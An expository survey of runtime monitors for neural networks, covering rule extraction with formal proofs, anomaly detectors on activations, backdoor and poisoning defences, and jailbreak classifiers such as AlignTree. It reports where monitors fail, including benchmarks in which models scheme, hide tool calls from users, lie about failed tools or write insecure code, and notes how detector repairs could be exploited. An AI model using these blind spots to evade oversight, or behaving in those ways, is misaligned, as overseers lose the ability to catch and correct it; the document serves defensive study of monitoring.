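To prove a rule for the digit 5, Prophecy sends nine queries to a solver called Marabou, one for each of the other digits. For each query, Marabou checks whether any input in a given region gets a higher score for that digit than for 5. If Marabou shows that no such input exists for any of the nine digits, this proves the rule for that region.

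The proof covers only part of the region defined by the rule. Prophecy takes the training images that satisfy the rule and finds the lowest and highest value of each pixel, and of each neuron in the chosen layer. Marabou considers only inputs that stay within all of these ranges. If a corner pixel was black in all of those training images, the proof does not cover a new image with a stray mark in that corner, even if the new image satisfies the rule. The neuron ranges also lie within the rule's thresholds, since every image used to compute them satisfied the rule.

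If Marabou finds a counterexample or runs out of time, Prophecy shrinks the region. It first fixes the layer's values to those of a single training image, and if that isn't enough, it fixes the pixels too. The last step always succeeds because it only confirms what the network does with one image it has already processed, so anyone who relies on a proved rule needs to know which step proved it.

Proofs are harder for larger networks because each neuron that could be either on or off can double the number of cases to check. Fixing neurons as on or off removes cases but makes the rule apply to fewer inputs. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues tested the method on a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The network has six layers of 50 neurons and outputs one of five instructions. One rule at the fifth layer, for the output "clear of conflict", covered 109,417 of the 384,221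 recorded inputs. To prove that the rule implied this output, they had to fix 48 of the layer's 50 neurons.

They also tried rules that fix neurons in all the earlier layers. Such a rule turns that part of the network into a linear function, so each proof took only about a minute. But they needed 3,600 of these rules to cover 5,532 inputs, or about 1.5 inputs per rule.

The fifth-layer rule was still useful as an intermediate step in longer proofs. To prove that every input in a region produces "clear of conflict", it's enough to prove that every input in the region satisfies the rule and that the rule implies that output. For one region, this took 7 minutes instead of 31. For another, a direct proof hadn't finished after 12 hours, but the rule made it possible to split the proof into many parallel jobs, none of which took more than 2 hours 10 minutes.

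A proof also requires an output property written as a formula over the network's outputs, such as "the score for 5 is the highest." Correctness can't be written this way because it depends on the true answer, which nobody has for every possible input in a region. Gopinath and colleagues ran into this problem in 2025 with a network that predicts the noise made by an aircraft wing section. They extracted rules for when its predictions were within 0.192 of the true value. For the proof, they had to use a weaker property, that the prediction stays within the range of outputs for the matching training examples, plus a margin of 0.192.

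"Harmful" is even further out of reach. No known formula over a language model's output scores separates harmful answers from harmless ones, so a solver has nothing to check. At most, it might prove that a certain pattern of neurons always leads to a certain next token. For monitoring language models, then, the rules have to be judged by their performance on held-out data, like any other classifier. (Proving that small changes to an input can't flip a monitor's verdict is a separate problem, which belongs with deliberate evasion.)

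### Handwritten digits

The clearest results in the 2025 paper come from a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. All three rules below had 100% precision on the training data.

| What the rule predicts | Neurons in the layer | Test precision | Test recall | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network correctly answers 5 | 10 | 100% | 78% | complete, in 15 seconds |
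| The network correctly answers 2 | 32 | 95% | 18% | against six of the nine other digits |
| The network is wrong | 32 | 80% | 30% | none reported |

The result for 5 is less impressive than it looks because the rule nearly restates the network's answer. The rule applies to a layer at the end of the network that has one neuron for each digit. It requires the neuron for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and sets an upper limit for each of the other nine. Eight of those limits are below 1,779, so for those digits the conclusion follows almost directly from comparing the thresholds. Only the limit for 9, at 2,664, is higher than the threshold for 5, so only that comparison really needs the solver.

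The rule for 2 comes from one layer earlier and tests the on/off states of 15 neurons. Marabou ruled out the digits 4 to 9 but timed out on 0, 1 and 3, and the attempt took 20 minutes. More time might not have helped, because the rule may have real counterexamples. About one in twenty of the test images that matched the rule weren't correctly classified as 2.

Only the third rule could serve as an alarm. It flags images that the network is likely to get wrong, and four out of five of its alarms were correct on new data, even though errors on MNIST are rare. However, it missed 70% of the errors, and it can't be proved because there is no formula for "wrong" either.

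### Overfitting on CLIP

Gopinath and colleagues then applied Prophecy to CLIP, a vision-language model that matches images with captions. CLIP labeled 5,173 photographs as cars or trucks with 98.1% accuracy. The researchers used all 97 images it got wrong and 400 it got right. The chosen layer outputs 1,024 numbers for each of 257 positions, so each image's activation had 263,168 numbers. The published recall figures imply that 348 images, including 48 errors, were used for training and 149, including 49 errors, for testing.

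The best rule for errors tested three neurons. All 21 training images that matched it were errors, but only 4 of the 11 matching test images were, for a precision of 36% and a recall of 8%. Since 33% of the test images were errors, choosing 11 at random would have done about as well. The rule for correct answers matched 103 test images, of which 67% were correct, the same share as in the whole test set.

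This pattern is typical of overfitting when there are 756 neurons for every training example. Suppose none of the neurons were related to CLIP's errors. For any one neuron, the chance that its five lowest or five highest values all belong to errors would be about 1 in 12,000. Among 263,168 neurons, about 22 would still be expected to isolate at least five errors perfectly with a single test. Further tests have fewer examples to separate, so a pure leaf is even easier to reach. Perfect precision on the training data, which Prophecy uses to select rules, is therefore no evidence that a rule works.

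A second experiment divided the images into four groups, by whether they showed a car or a truck and whether CLIP classified them correctly. The two best rules for errors together matched 12 test images and were right about 4 of them. The rules for correct answers had a precision of about 59%, well above the 34% of images in each of the two correctly classified groups. However, much of that gain may come from telling cars from trucks, which is easier than detecting CLIP's errors.

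The paper reports no linear probe on the same activations, so the experiment can't show whether the tree missed information about CLIP's errors or the layer contains none. Reducing the 263,168 numbers to a few dozen before fitting the tree would also have been a useful check.

### Guards for a taxiing aircraft

Rules over neurons did better on a network with far fewer neurons to search. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studied TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line, in metres, and the angle between its heading and the line, in degrees.

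They defined a failure as an error of more than 1 metre or more than 5 degrees, and used 5,554 images to extract rules for failures. The rules covered the 160 neurons in three layers near the output. One rule combined eight tests on seven neurons and matched 755 images, all of them failures. They kept the rules that matched the most images and used them as a run-time guard that rejects any image satisfying at least one rule.

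On 11,108 other images, the guard rejected 1,983, or 18%. The average heading error fell from 7.86 degrees over all the images to 6.39 degrees over the accepted ones, and the average position error fell from 1.19 to 1.07 metres. For the safety analysis, Păsăreanu and colleagues also sorted headings into three categories. TaxiNet chose the wrong category for 58% of the rejected images and 24% of the accepted ones. The guard therefore rejected about a third of the images that TaxiNet had put in the wrong category and 11% of those it had put in the right one. The rules also targeted position errors, so these category figures test them only partially, but they show that the rules carried over to new images.

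When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it stops after ten rejections in a row. Păsăreanu and colleagues included this procedure in a mathematical model of the whole aircraft system, in which the guard lowered the chance of leaving the taxiway or turning too far. The model treats each new image as an independent draw with a 17.9% chance of rejection, so the chance of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. In practice, images taken moments apart share glare and shadows, so long runs of rejections would be much more common than the model predicts. The analysis also assumes that conditions in use match those in the dataset.

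Some of the same researchers used neuron rules against poisoned training data in *AntidoteRT* (2022). In a poisoning attack, someone adds images with a hidden trigger, such as a small patch, to the training set so that the network later mislabels any image containing the trigger. AntidoteRT extracts rules from the network's activations on clean and poisoned images. It flags new images that match the rules for poisoned ones and uses the rules to guess their correct labels. It outperformed existing defences, including NeuralCleanse, against two kinds of attack, even when the researchers gave NeuralCleanse the actual trigger. Unlike the defences it beat, however, AntidoteRT needs a few poisoned examples to learn from, which a developer who doesn't know about an attack won't have.

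### Prophecy against two other monitors

*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2024) compared Prophecy with two other tools for predicting when a network is wrong. Gopinath and Păsăreanu had also developed Prophecy.

- Prophecy fits a separate tree at each layer it uses, to separate the network's correct answers from its errors. The layers then vote, and a tie counts as an alarm.
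- SelfChecker fits a density model for each class at each layer. It raises an alarm if most of the selected layers point to a different class from the network's answer.
- DeepInfer works backwards from the network's weights to derive conditions that an input should meet, and raises an alarm if an input violates too many of them.

The test covered 29 small networks for tabular data, such as credit records, and one image network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between alarms and errors, which is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for one no better than chance. Pinconschi and colleagues concluded that DeepInfer generally did best, with an average of 0.41 on the tabular networks, ahead of SelfChecker at 0.33 and Prophecy at 0.31.

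The published counts don't support this ranking. DeepInfer is listed as correctly flagging 3,938 errors on the image network, but the network made only 1,955. If the columns for correct alarms and false alarms are swapped, the DeepInfer and Prophecy counts match the known number of errors on all 30 networks. SelfChecker's counts are consistent for the image network, but its tabular counts are based on 538 errors for each of the 12 bank-marketing networks, when the real number ranged from 189 to 538. Swapping the two columns back gives the recalculated figures below.

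| Monitor | Tabular average, published | Tabular average, recalculated | Image network, published | Image network, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfer | 0.41 | −0.05 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| SelfChecker | 0.33 | unknown | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Prophecy | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Prophecy, balanced training data | not tested | not tested | 0.50 | 0.47 |

If the columns are swapped, DeepInfer did no better than chance on the tabular networks, and Prophecy was modestly useful. SelfChecker was clearly best on the image network.

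Prophecy caught far more errors with balanced training data. The image network had made few errors on its own training data, so the trees had few to learn from and rarely predicted one. On the corrected counts, Prophecy caught about 10% of the errors without balancing, with a false positive rate of 1%. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers in the training data, it caught 73%, but the false positive rate rose to 19%. Part of the improvement therefore comes from raising more alarms, which a lower threshold on the trees' scores might also have achieved. SelfChecker caught 64% with a false positive rate of under 3%.

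But Prophecy used far less computation. It checked the 10,000 test images in 26 seconds, while SelfChecker took more than 22 minutes. Gopinath and colleagues later ran inputs through the stored tree instead of searching a list of extracted rules, which cut Prophecy's monitoring time by about 70% on average. A monitor doesn't need the explicit rules to run, but they are useful for inspection and proofs.

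Pinconschi and colleagues also found the tools' results hard to reproduce. They matched DeepInfer's original results on only two of its four datasets, partly because its scripts contained hard-coded values and differed from model to model. They reproduced SelfChecker's results on the one network that came with it. Neither tool ran on the other's type of data without code changes, while Prophecy ran on both. But Prophecy gave different results from run to run until they fixed the random seed, so users should check that its rules reappear with other seeds.

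### Trees that read driving conditions

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) compared monitors that tried to predict when a self-driving car's object detector would miss an object in a camera image. The monitors used the weather, the type of scene, the time of day, and measures of brightness, blur, contrast and clarity. One monitor, a decision tree, did about as well as random guessing. This is little evidence about how well trees work on activations, because the tree had no access to the network's internals.

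The tree correctly flagged errors in 19.3% of all the images and raised false alarms in 20.6%. A monitor that raised alarms at random scored 20.2% and 23.6%. The error rates implied by the published figures vary from 40% to 47% between monitors that should have been tested on the same images, so small differences between monitors are weak evidence that one is better. Salvi and colleagues' own monitor, based on fuzzy rules, raised false alarms in only 1.4% of the images but correctly flagged errors in only 1.8%.

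They chose these inputs partly because a monitor that reads neurons needs access to the network and may stop working when developers retrain it. A rule about rain at night is also easier to understand than one about neuron 139,445, though this doesn't settle whether people can understand neuron rules. But weather and lighting only indicate when errors are more likely. Many images taken in the same conditions differ in whether the detector misses something, and no classifier using only those conditions can tell them apart.

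## Monitors trained only on normal behaviour

An anomaly detector needs only examples of normal behaviour, which are easy to record in any quantity. The trees in the previous section needed examples of a network's mistakes, and developers may have none for the failures that worry them most. A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules) has no past examples, and nobody wants to let a model cause real damage just to record its activations.

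The case for using an anomaly detector as a safety monitor has three premises:

1. Bad behaviour produces unusual activations.
2. Unusual activations mostly come from bad behaviour.
3. The examples of normal behaviour cover normal use.

The monitor misses the failures it is meant to catch if the first premise is false, and raises too many false alarms if either of the others is. More training data can make the third premise true, but the second can be false even when the data covers normal behaviour very well, because harm is rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and one harmless request in a thousand is unlike anything in the training data. These unusual harmless requests then outnumber the harmful ones ten to one.

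### Stored on/off patterns

The simplest detector of this kind keeps a list of what it has met before. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, reduced each activation to a row of bits, with 1 for a neuron above zero and 0 for any other. They ran the training images through the finished network again and stored, for each class, the patterns of the images that the network classified correctly. In use, the monitor compares a new pattern p with the stored set Z for the class that the network has just chosen. It raises an alarm if

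min H(p, q) > κ, over all patterns q in Z

H is the Hamming distance, the number of neurons whose on/off state differs between two patterns, and κ is a tolerance. At κ = 0, only an exact match with a stored pattern counts as normal. In a layer of 40 neurons, with a tolerance of 2, each stored pattern makes 821 patterns count as normal, including itself.

Cheng and colleagues stored the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes-no tests. A lookup takes time proportional to the number of neurons, regardless of how many patterns are stored. These diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so in larger layers the monitor covers only the neurons that most influence the output.

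They tested the monitor on handwritten digits and on traffic signs, where it covered only the stop sign. Their published percentages correspond to the counts below.

| Test images | Tolerance κ | Alarms | Alarms on misclassified images | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 digits | 0 | 766 | 82 | 11% |
| | 1 | 201 | 44 | 22% |
| | 2 | 60 | 19 | 32% |
| 240 images, stop-sign monitor | 0 | 79 | 8 | 10% |
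| | 1 | 36 | 7 | 19% |
| | 2 | 17 | 7 | 41% |
| | 3 | 11 | 6 | 55% |

For stop signs, raising the tolerance removed 66 of the 71 false alarms and lost only two correct alarms, although these numbers are very small. The trade-off was worse for digits, where the share of the network's 119 errors that the monitor caught fell from 69% to 16%.

An alarm from this monitor proves that no stored pattern is within the tolerance of the current one. Cheng and colleagues consider this certainty useful for certifying a safety system, and later pattern monitors add guarantees about small changes to the input. But the alarm proves only that the pattern is new, and the network may still have classified the image correctly. Even at the highest tolerances, it had done so for 45% of the stop-sign alarms and 68% of the digit alarms.

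### Measuring distance from normal

On/off patterns suit layers that set negative values to zero. The residual stream of a language model has no natural cut-off, so detectors there usually measure how far an activation lies from the normal ones. A detector could check each neuron separately and raise an alarm if any value is more than three standard deviations from its mean. As Cheng and colleagues point out in their 2023 tutorial, this check misses unusual combinations of individually ordinary values.

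The Mahalanobis distance takes combinations into account:

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the normal activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how the neurons vary together. If two neurons each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, the activation (2, 2) has a distance of 2.1. The activation (2, −2) has a distance of 8.9, because the two neurons rarely move in opposite directions.

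For 4,096 neurons, the covariance matrix Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse unless there are more examples than neurons. Designers therefore often keep only the variances or the main directions of variation, or shrink the estimate towards a simpler matrix. The Mahalanobis distance also treats normal activations as a single bell-shaped cloud, whereas a Gaussian mixture model allows several.

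The local outlier factor (LOF) makes no assumption about the overall shape. It compares how crowded the space is around the new activation with how crowded it is around that activation's k nearest neighbours:

density(h) = 1 / (average of max(d(h, b), r(b)) over the k neighbours b)

LOF(h) = (average density of the k neighbours) / density(h)

In these formulas, d is the distance between two activations, and r(b) is the distance from b to its own k-th neighbour. Including r(b) stops very close pairs from producing huge densities. A score near 1 is ordinary, while a score of 3 means the activation's surroundings are a third as dense as those of its neighbours. A gap that is normal in a loose cluster can therefore count as an anomaly next to a tight one.

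A one-class SVM draws a boundary around the normal examples. It uses a kernel, like the SVMs described earlier, but with no second class it separates the examples from the origin of the kernel's space:

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ max(0, ρ − w·φ(h_i))

score(h) = Σ α_i K(h_i, h) − ρ

The function φ maps an activation into the kernel's space, n is the number of examples, and ρ sets how far the boundary lies from the origin. The monitor raises an alarm when the score is negative. The designer chooses ν, between 0 and 1, which is the maximum share of training examples that can fall outside the boundary and the minimum share that become support vectors. Setting ν to 0.1 allows a false positive rate of up to 10% on the training data, but the rate on new data can be higher.

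An isolation forest measures how easy it is to separate an activation from the rest. Each tree takes a small random sample, typically 256 normal examples, and splits it repeatedly by choosing a neuron at random and then a random threshold within that neuron's range. An outlier usually ends up alone after few splits. The score is

s(h) = 2^(−E(h)/c(n))

where E(h) is the average number of splits over all the trees and c(n) is the number expected for a sample of n examples, about 10.2 for 256. An activation that needs 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that needs only 5 scores 0.71.

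Random splits work poorly if the anomaly affects only a few of thousands of neurons. The trees usually stop after eight splits, so a forest of 100 makes at most 800 tests on any one activation vector. If the anomaly is in a single neuron out of 4,096, the chance that any of those tests involves that neuron is at most 18%.

The other methods use every neuron, but they have no information about which differences matter. In the earlier example of 4,096 independent neurons, where the harmful activations centre on a point 2 standard deviations from the harmless ones, a linear probe along the right direction reaches an AUROC of 0.92. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a harmless activation averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. Harmful activations average only 4 more, so the AUROC for this distance is 0.51. For the detector to catch half the harmful activations at a false positive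 rate of 1%, their centre would have to lie about 14.5 standard deviations away. To be detected, bad behaviour must therefore change the activations by an amount that is large compared with all the other ways in which they vary.

Real activations vary in far fewer directions, which makes the task easier. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) sorted safe inputs to the language model LLaMA3-8B into clusters and looked at the SAE features most often active in each. In a typical cluster, 22 directions accounted for 90% of the variance in those features.

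### NIC, a chain of one-class SVMs

One-class SVMs had an early success against adversarial examples, images with small alterations that make a network misclassify them. Earlier detectors tended to work only against attacks that their designers had anticipated. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *NIC*, short for neural network invariant checking, tried to avoid this by learning from clean images alone. Their method has three stages:

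1. Fit a one-class SVM to the activations of each layer.
2. Derive class probabilities from each layer, and fit a one-class SVM to the probabilities of each pair of neighbouring layers. On a clean image, the network's leaning towards one class or another should develop from layer to layer in a familiar way.
3. Give all these SVMs' scores to a final one-class SVM, which decides whether to raise an alarm.

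*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) retested NIC and seven other detectors against attackers who did not know there was a detector. "White-box" attackers knew the network's weights, while "black-box" attackers could only send it images. The figures are average detection rates.

| Dataset | White-box, NIC | White-box, best other detector | Black-box, NIC | Black-box, best other detector |
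|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.8% | 94.6% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 85.7% | 58.5% | 79.8% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 78.7% | 67.1% | 58.2% | 93.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 100% | 45.9% | 100% | 73.9% |

NIC performed best against white-box attacks on all four datasets. Against black-box attacks on SVHN and CIFAR-10, it performed much worse than SFAD, an ensemble of neural networks that Aldahdooh and colleagues had developed themselves. NIC's false positive rate was about 10% throughout, which matches the ν of 0.1 in its final SVM. That rate is high for a system that processes mostly clean images.

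On Tiny ImageNet, NIC detected every example from all 21 attack settings, including weak ones, although the network itself classified only 65% of clean images correctly. This result needs a further check because the single-layer SVMs used an RBF kernel with γ = 1 on up to 5,000 principal components. At that setting, all images outside the training set can look equally unfamiliar to an SVM, whether altered or not. Measuring the false positive rate on clean images that were not used to fit any of the SVMs would show whether this happened.

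### "Quirky" language models

Even without an attacker supplying adversarial images, a model can go wrong because it has learned a bad rule. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano described in 2022, tries to flag cases where a model reaches its answer in an unusual way, without anyone having to identify how it did so. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested the idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, using models they had deliberately given a second way of answering.

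Johnston and colleagues adapted a set of question-answering tasks that Mallen and colleagues published in 2024. In the original version, a prompt that mentions "Alice" calls for the correct answer, while one that mentions "Bob" calls for the answer given by a faulty rule. The topics include arithmetic, city populations, science questions, which hemisphere a city is in, the sentiment of a text, and whether one statement follows from another. Johnston's group fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each task.

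In the original design, every normal prompt contains the word "Alice", so a detector can succeed by flagging any prompt without it. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. They fitted the detectors to trusted examples, using the easiest quarter of the questions and four of the Alice-like names, and tested them on the hardest quarter with the other twelve names of each kind. For a Mahalanobis detector on Mistral, adding names raised the AUROC only on modular addition and lowered it substantially on many other tasks. Much of the success on the original version probably came from recognising the name.

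Some detectors were "online", meaning they learned only from the trusted examples. Others were "offline" and also used the test examples, without labels. The table gives the average AUROC over all tasks.

| Detector | Also uses unlabelled test data? | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy on activations | yes | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| LOF on activations | no | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Mahalanobis on activations | no | 0.82 | 0.74 |
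| LOF on attributions | no | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Mahalanobis on attributions | no | 0.83 | 0.64 |

The quantum entropy score gives extra weight to distance along a direction in which the test examples vary more than the trusted ones. This partly solves the problem of not knowing which direction matters. However, Bob-like prompts were common in the test data. If only one prompt in 10,000 were anomalous, the anomalies would add little variance and the direction would be much harder to find.

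The attribution detectors estimate how much replacing the output of each part of the model's attention modules would change its answer, and look for unusual patterns in those effects. They were no better on average than the activation detectors, but they sometimes did modestly better than chance where the activation detectors failed completely.

The choice between classical detectors on activations hardly mattered. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis detector had a correlation of 0.97 with those of LOF and 0.99 with those of a simple count of active SAE features that had never been active on trusted data. Their correlation with the AUROCs of LOF on attributions was only 0.60, but simply combining activations and attributions didn't improve detection.

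The task mattered far more. On Llama's five arithmetic tasks, the average AUROC over all detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97, and at least one detector reached 1.00 on each task. On its five other tasks, the average was between 0.42 and 0.53, and no detector exceeded 0.74. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because on three of those five tasks Llama had not learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name, so there was little to detect. It had learned the faulty rule on populations and sentiment, but the best AUROCs were still only 0.58 and 0.74. On Mistral, detection worked well for populations (average 0.91) but not for sentiment (0.49).

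The successful detectors may have responded to the kind of character in the prompt as much as to the faulty reasoning. On Mistral, LOF scored 0.84 on questions where the correct answer and the faulty rule's answer agree, and 0.81 where they differ. Detection also worked well for Mistral on modular addition, even though the name in the prompt made little difference to its answers. Using more names makes it harder for a detector to rely on the character, but doesn't rule it out, because the model itself has to tell the two groups of names apart.

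Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks, and that the methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses. They also tried a supervised probe modelled on the probe that had scored over 99% on sleeper agents. They trained theirs to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, and it reached only 0.64 on Mistral.

A later paper, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), uses influence functions instead of activations to test whether trusted data can account for the model's behaviour. Influence functions estimate how strongly particular training examples affect an output. The paper reports AUROCs of at least 0.98 on several types of language-model backdoor, even when the attacker has disguised the activations.

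### How unusual harmful behaviour looks

In the quirky models, the abnormal behaviour was a wrong answer to a simple question. Chen and colleagues tested six language models with more directly harmful material, which consisted of hateful language, adversarial attacks and requests for harmful content. For each model, they fitted the detectors to activations at the last token of its response, using about 206,000 safe examples. The ranges below cover the five models with at least eight billion parameters.

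| Monitor | AUROC | Recall at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, trained with harmful examples | 0.972–0.993 | 90.5–96.4% |
| LearnedMask-LoRA, based on an SAE | 0.896–0.919 | 45.0–71.9% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.861–0.942 | 38.1–72.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.843–0.914 | 40.9–64.1% |
| One-class SVM | 0.829–0.886 | 18.5–69.4% |
| Deep SVDD, a neural anomaly detector | 0.389–0.665 | 2.2–11.6% |

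The first premise therefore holds well enough to be useful for this kind of material. The AUROCs understate the practical gap between the one-class SVM and the linear probe. At a 5% false positive rate, the SVM missed between 31% and 82% of harmful cases, while the probe missed less than 10%.

When trained without harmful examples, the classical methods did much better than Deep SVDD, which trains a neural network to map normal examples close to a single point. LearnedMask-LoRA, one of Chen and colleagues' own methods, groups safe examples into clusters and adapts a version of the SAE to each cluster. It then measures how badly the version for the nearest cluster reconstructs a new activation. Its average AUROC was 0.909, only slightly higher than the Gaussian mixture's 0.903 despite the extra work.

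Harm that resembles ordinary work is much harder to detect. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model, which is a language model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. They left seven kinds of failure out of the model's training data, then added the Mahalanobis distance of its activations to its score. The thresholds allowed false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations.

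| Failure absent from the training data | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Hiding tool calls from the user | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 38.1% |

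The improvement is real. In a related test, the best combination built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model did at least as well as a guard model twenty times larger used alone. But both monitors missed nearly all the insecure code and the lies about tools. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's activations can lose distinctions that were irrelevant to its training. If so, whether bad behaviour looks unusual depends on which network the detector reads, and no detector can recover a distinction missing from the activations.

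Backdoors are usually easier to detect. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) measures how much the last token's vector changes from each layer to the next. Its monitor calculates a Mahalanobis distance for each change, using only the variances, and combines the layers with a second Mahalanobis distance. With 200 clean examples for calibration, the monitor cut the average success rate of backdoor attacks to 0.9% on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.7% on Gemma-2-9B. It failed on two other backdoored models, where about 77% of attacks still succeeded. Both also misbehaved on clean inputs, so their "normal" activations already included the bad behaviour. The paper leaves them out of its main averages because the method assumes that the backdoor is dormant during calibration, but a developer who receives a model from someone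 else can't be sure of that.

*Conversational Context Classification* (Pan, 2026) fitted one-class SVMs to activations from two small language models to detect when a conversation leaves its topic. Some layers gave very good results, but this small study adds little to the evidence above. It used only 20 training prompts and 20 test prompts, and the off-topic examples included an easy case, a request for a margarita recipe in a set of prompts about AI. Pan also used labelled off-topic prompts to set the threshold, so the method did not rely only on normal examples.

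Tests of isolation forests as safety monitors for language models seem to be rare. *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption* (2026) applies them to language-model features, but to detect anomalies in time series encoded by the model rather than misbehaviour by the model itself. As a sensible baseline, it includes models with random weights, on which the forests' AUROC averaged 0.51.

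### Harmless surprises

Feng and colleagues tested the second premise by translating safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With the Mahalanobis distance added, it flagged 98.4%, although the threshold was set to allow only 1% false alarms on familiar conversations. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data reduced the share flagged to 7.6% without lowering the average recall on real failures.

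This repair is easy once someone has noticed the problem and confirmed that the flagged conversations are harmless. But each new language, file format or popular use could cause another surge of false alarms. An attacker could also exploit the repair, because it would make harmful requests in Swahili look less unusual too.

Chen and colleagues also found that detection got worse on new subject matter. They added two kinds of harmless text that were absent from the training data, everyday reasoning questions and ordinary requests for help. The AUROC of their simpler method, FreqMask-KM, fell from 0.76–0.94 to 0.27–0.75 across the six models. On three models it was below 0.5, so the detector tended to rank harmless text as more suspicious than harmful text.

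The detector from Min and colleagues exceeded its intended false positive rate even without a deliberate change of subject. They set its threshold for a rate of 10%, but the average on clean test inputs was between 12.5% and 15.7%, depending on the model. At those rates, a service with a million clean requests a day would get at least 125,000 false alarms daily.

Chen and colleagues found that a few labels could correct most of the errors on new harmless text. Harmful inputs and new harmless ones tended to fall into different clusters, so the researchers rescaled the scores within each cluster, using labels for 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data. The AUROCs of their two methods rose to between 0.96 and 0.99, about the same as for the supervised linear probe. A developer with plenty of normal data and a few known attacks could use this approach. But the reason for learning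 only from normal behaviour was to catch kinds of harm that nobody has labelled. The labelled harmful data came from the same kinds of harm as the test data, so the result doesn't show how well the corrected detector would do that.

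## Forests and support vector machines on language models

A developer who has collected examples of jailbreaks can use them to train a supervised monitor. Goren and colleagues trained a random forest this way for AlignTree, which reads a language model's activations as the model processes a prompt and blocks the request if the forest's score is too high. The forest's inputs are a few dozen scores that simpler detectors compute from the activations. Some of these detectors are linear and the rest are RBF SVMs.

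### How AlignTree scores a prompt

The linear scores measure how far an activation points along the model's refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that many chat models have a single direction in activation space that largely controls whether they refuse a request. To find it, Goren and colleagues subtract the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones:

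r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

They do this at every layer and at several token positions, which gives many candidates. They then try each candidate out on the model. Removing a good one from the activations makes the model refuse less, and adding it makes the model refuse more, with little effect on its other abilities. The best candidate becomes r*, and the score for an activation h is its projection on that direction:

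refusal score = h·r* / ‖r*‖

AlignTree computes this score for the last token of the prompt at every layer, so a model with 32 layers gives 32 scores.

This procedure picks the direction with the most influence on refusals, which needn't be the one that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. If a model isn't inclined to refuse a harmful prompt, the refusal score may be low too, and those are the prompts that a monitor most needs to catch. Goren and colleagues also cite evidence that refusal isn't purely linear. They therefore add a second set of scores, here for a model with 32 layers:

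1. Train an RBF SVM for every layer at each of eight token positions (the first three and last five tokens of the prompt), which makes 256 SVMs.
2. Keep the 16 that are most accurate on held-out prompts, half as many as there are layers.
3. Convert their outputs to probabilities by Platt scaling.
4. Give these 16 probabilities and the 32 refusal scores to a forest of 50 trees, each at most six tests deep.

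The SVMs that remain after the second step probably use mostly the activations of the last five tokens. A token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the activations of the first three tokens hold no information about the rest of the prompt.

The threshold for blocking a prompt is the one that maximises this quantity on validation data:

F = 1.04 × precision × recall / (0.04 × precision + recall)

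The formula strongly favours precision. A threshold with 99% precision and 70% recall scores 0.97, while one with 90% precision and 99% recall scores 0.90. In real traffic, where harmful prompts are much rarer, precision will be lower.

The two stages learn from different prompts. The refusal direction and the SVMs use harmful requests from five public collections and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The forest's examples include jailbreaks from two automated methods, PAIR and AutoDAN, as harmful prompts and XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, as harmless ones.

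### Results on nine models

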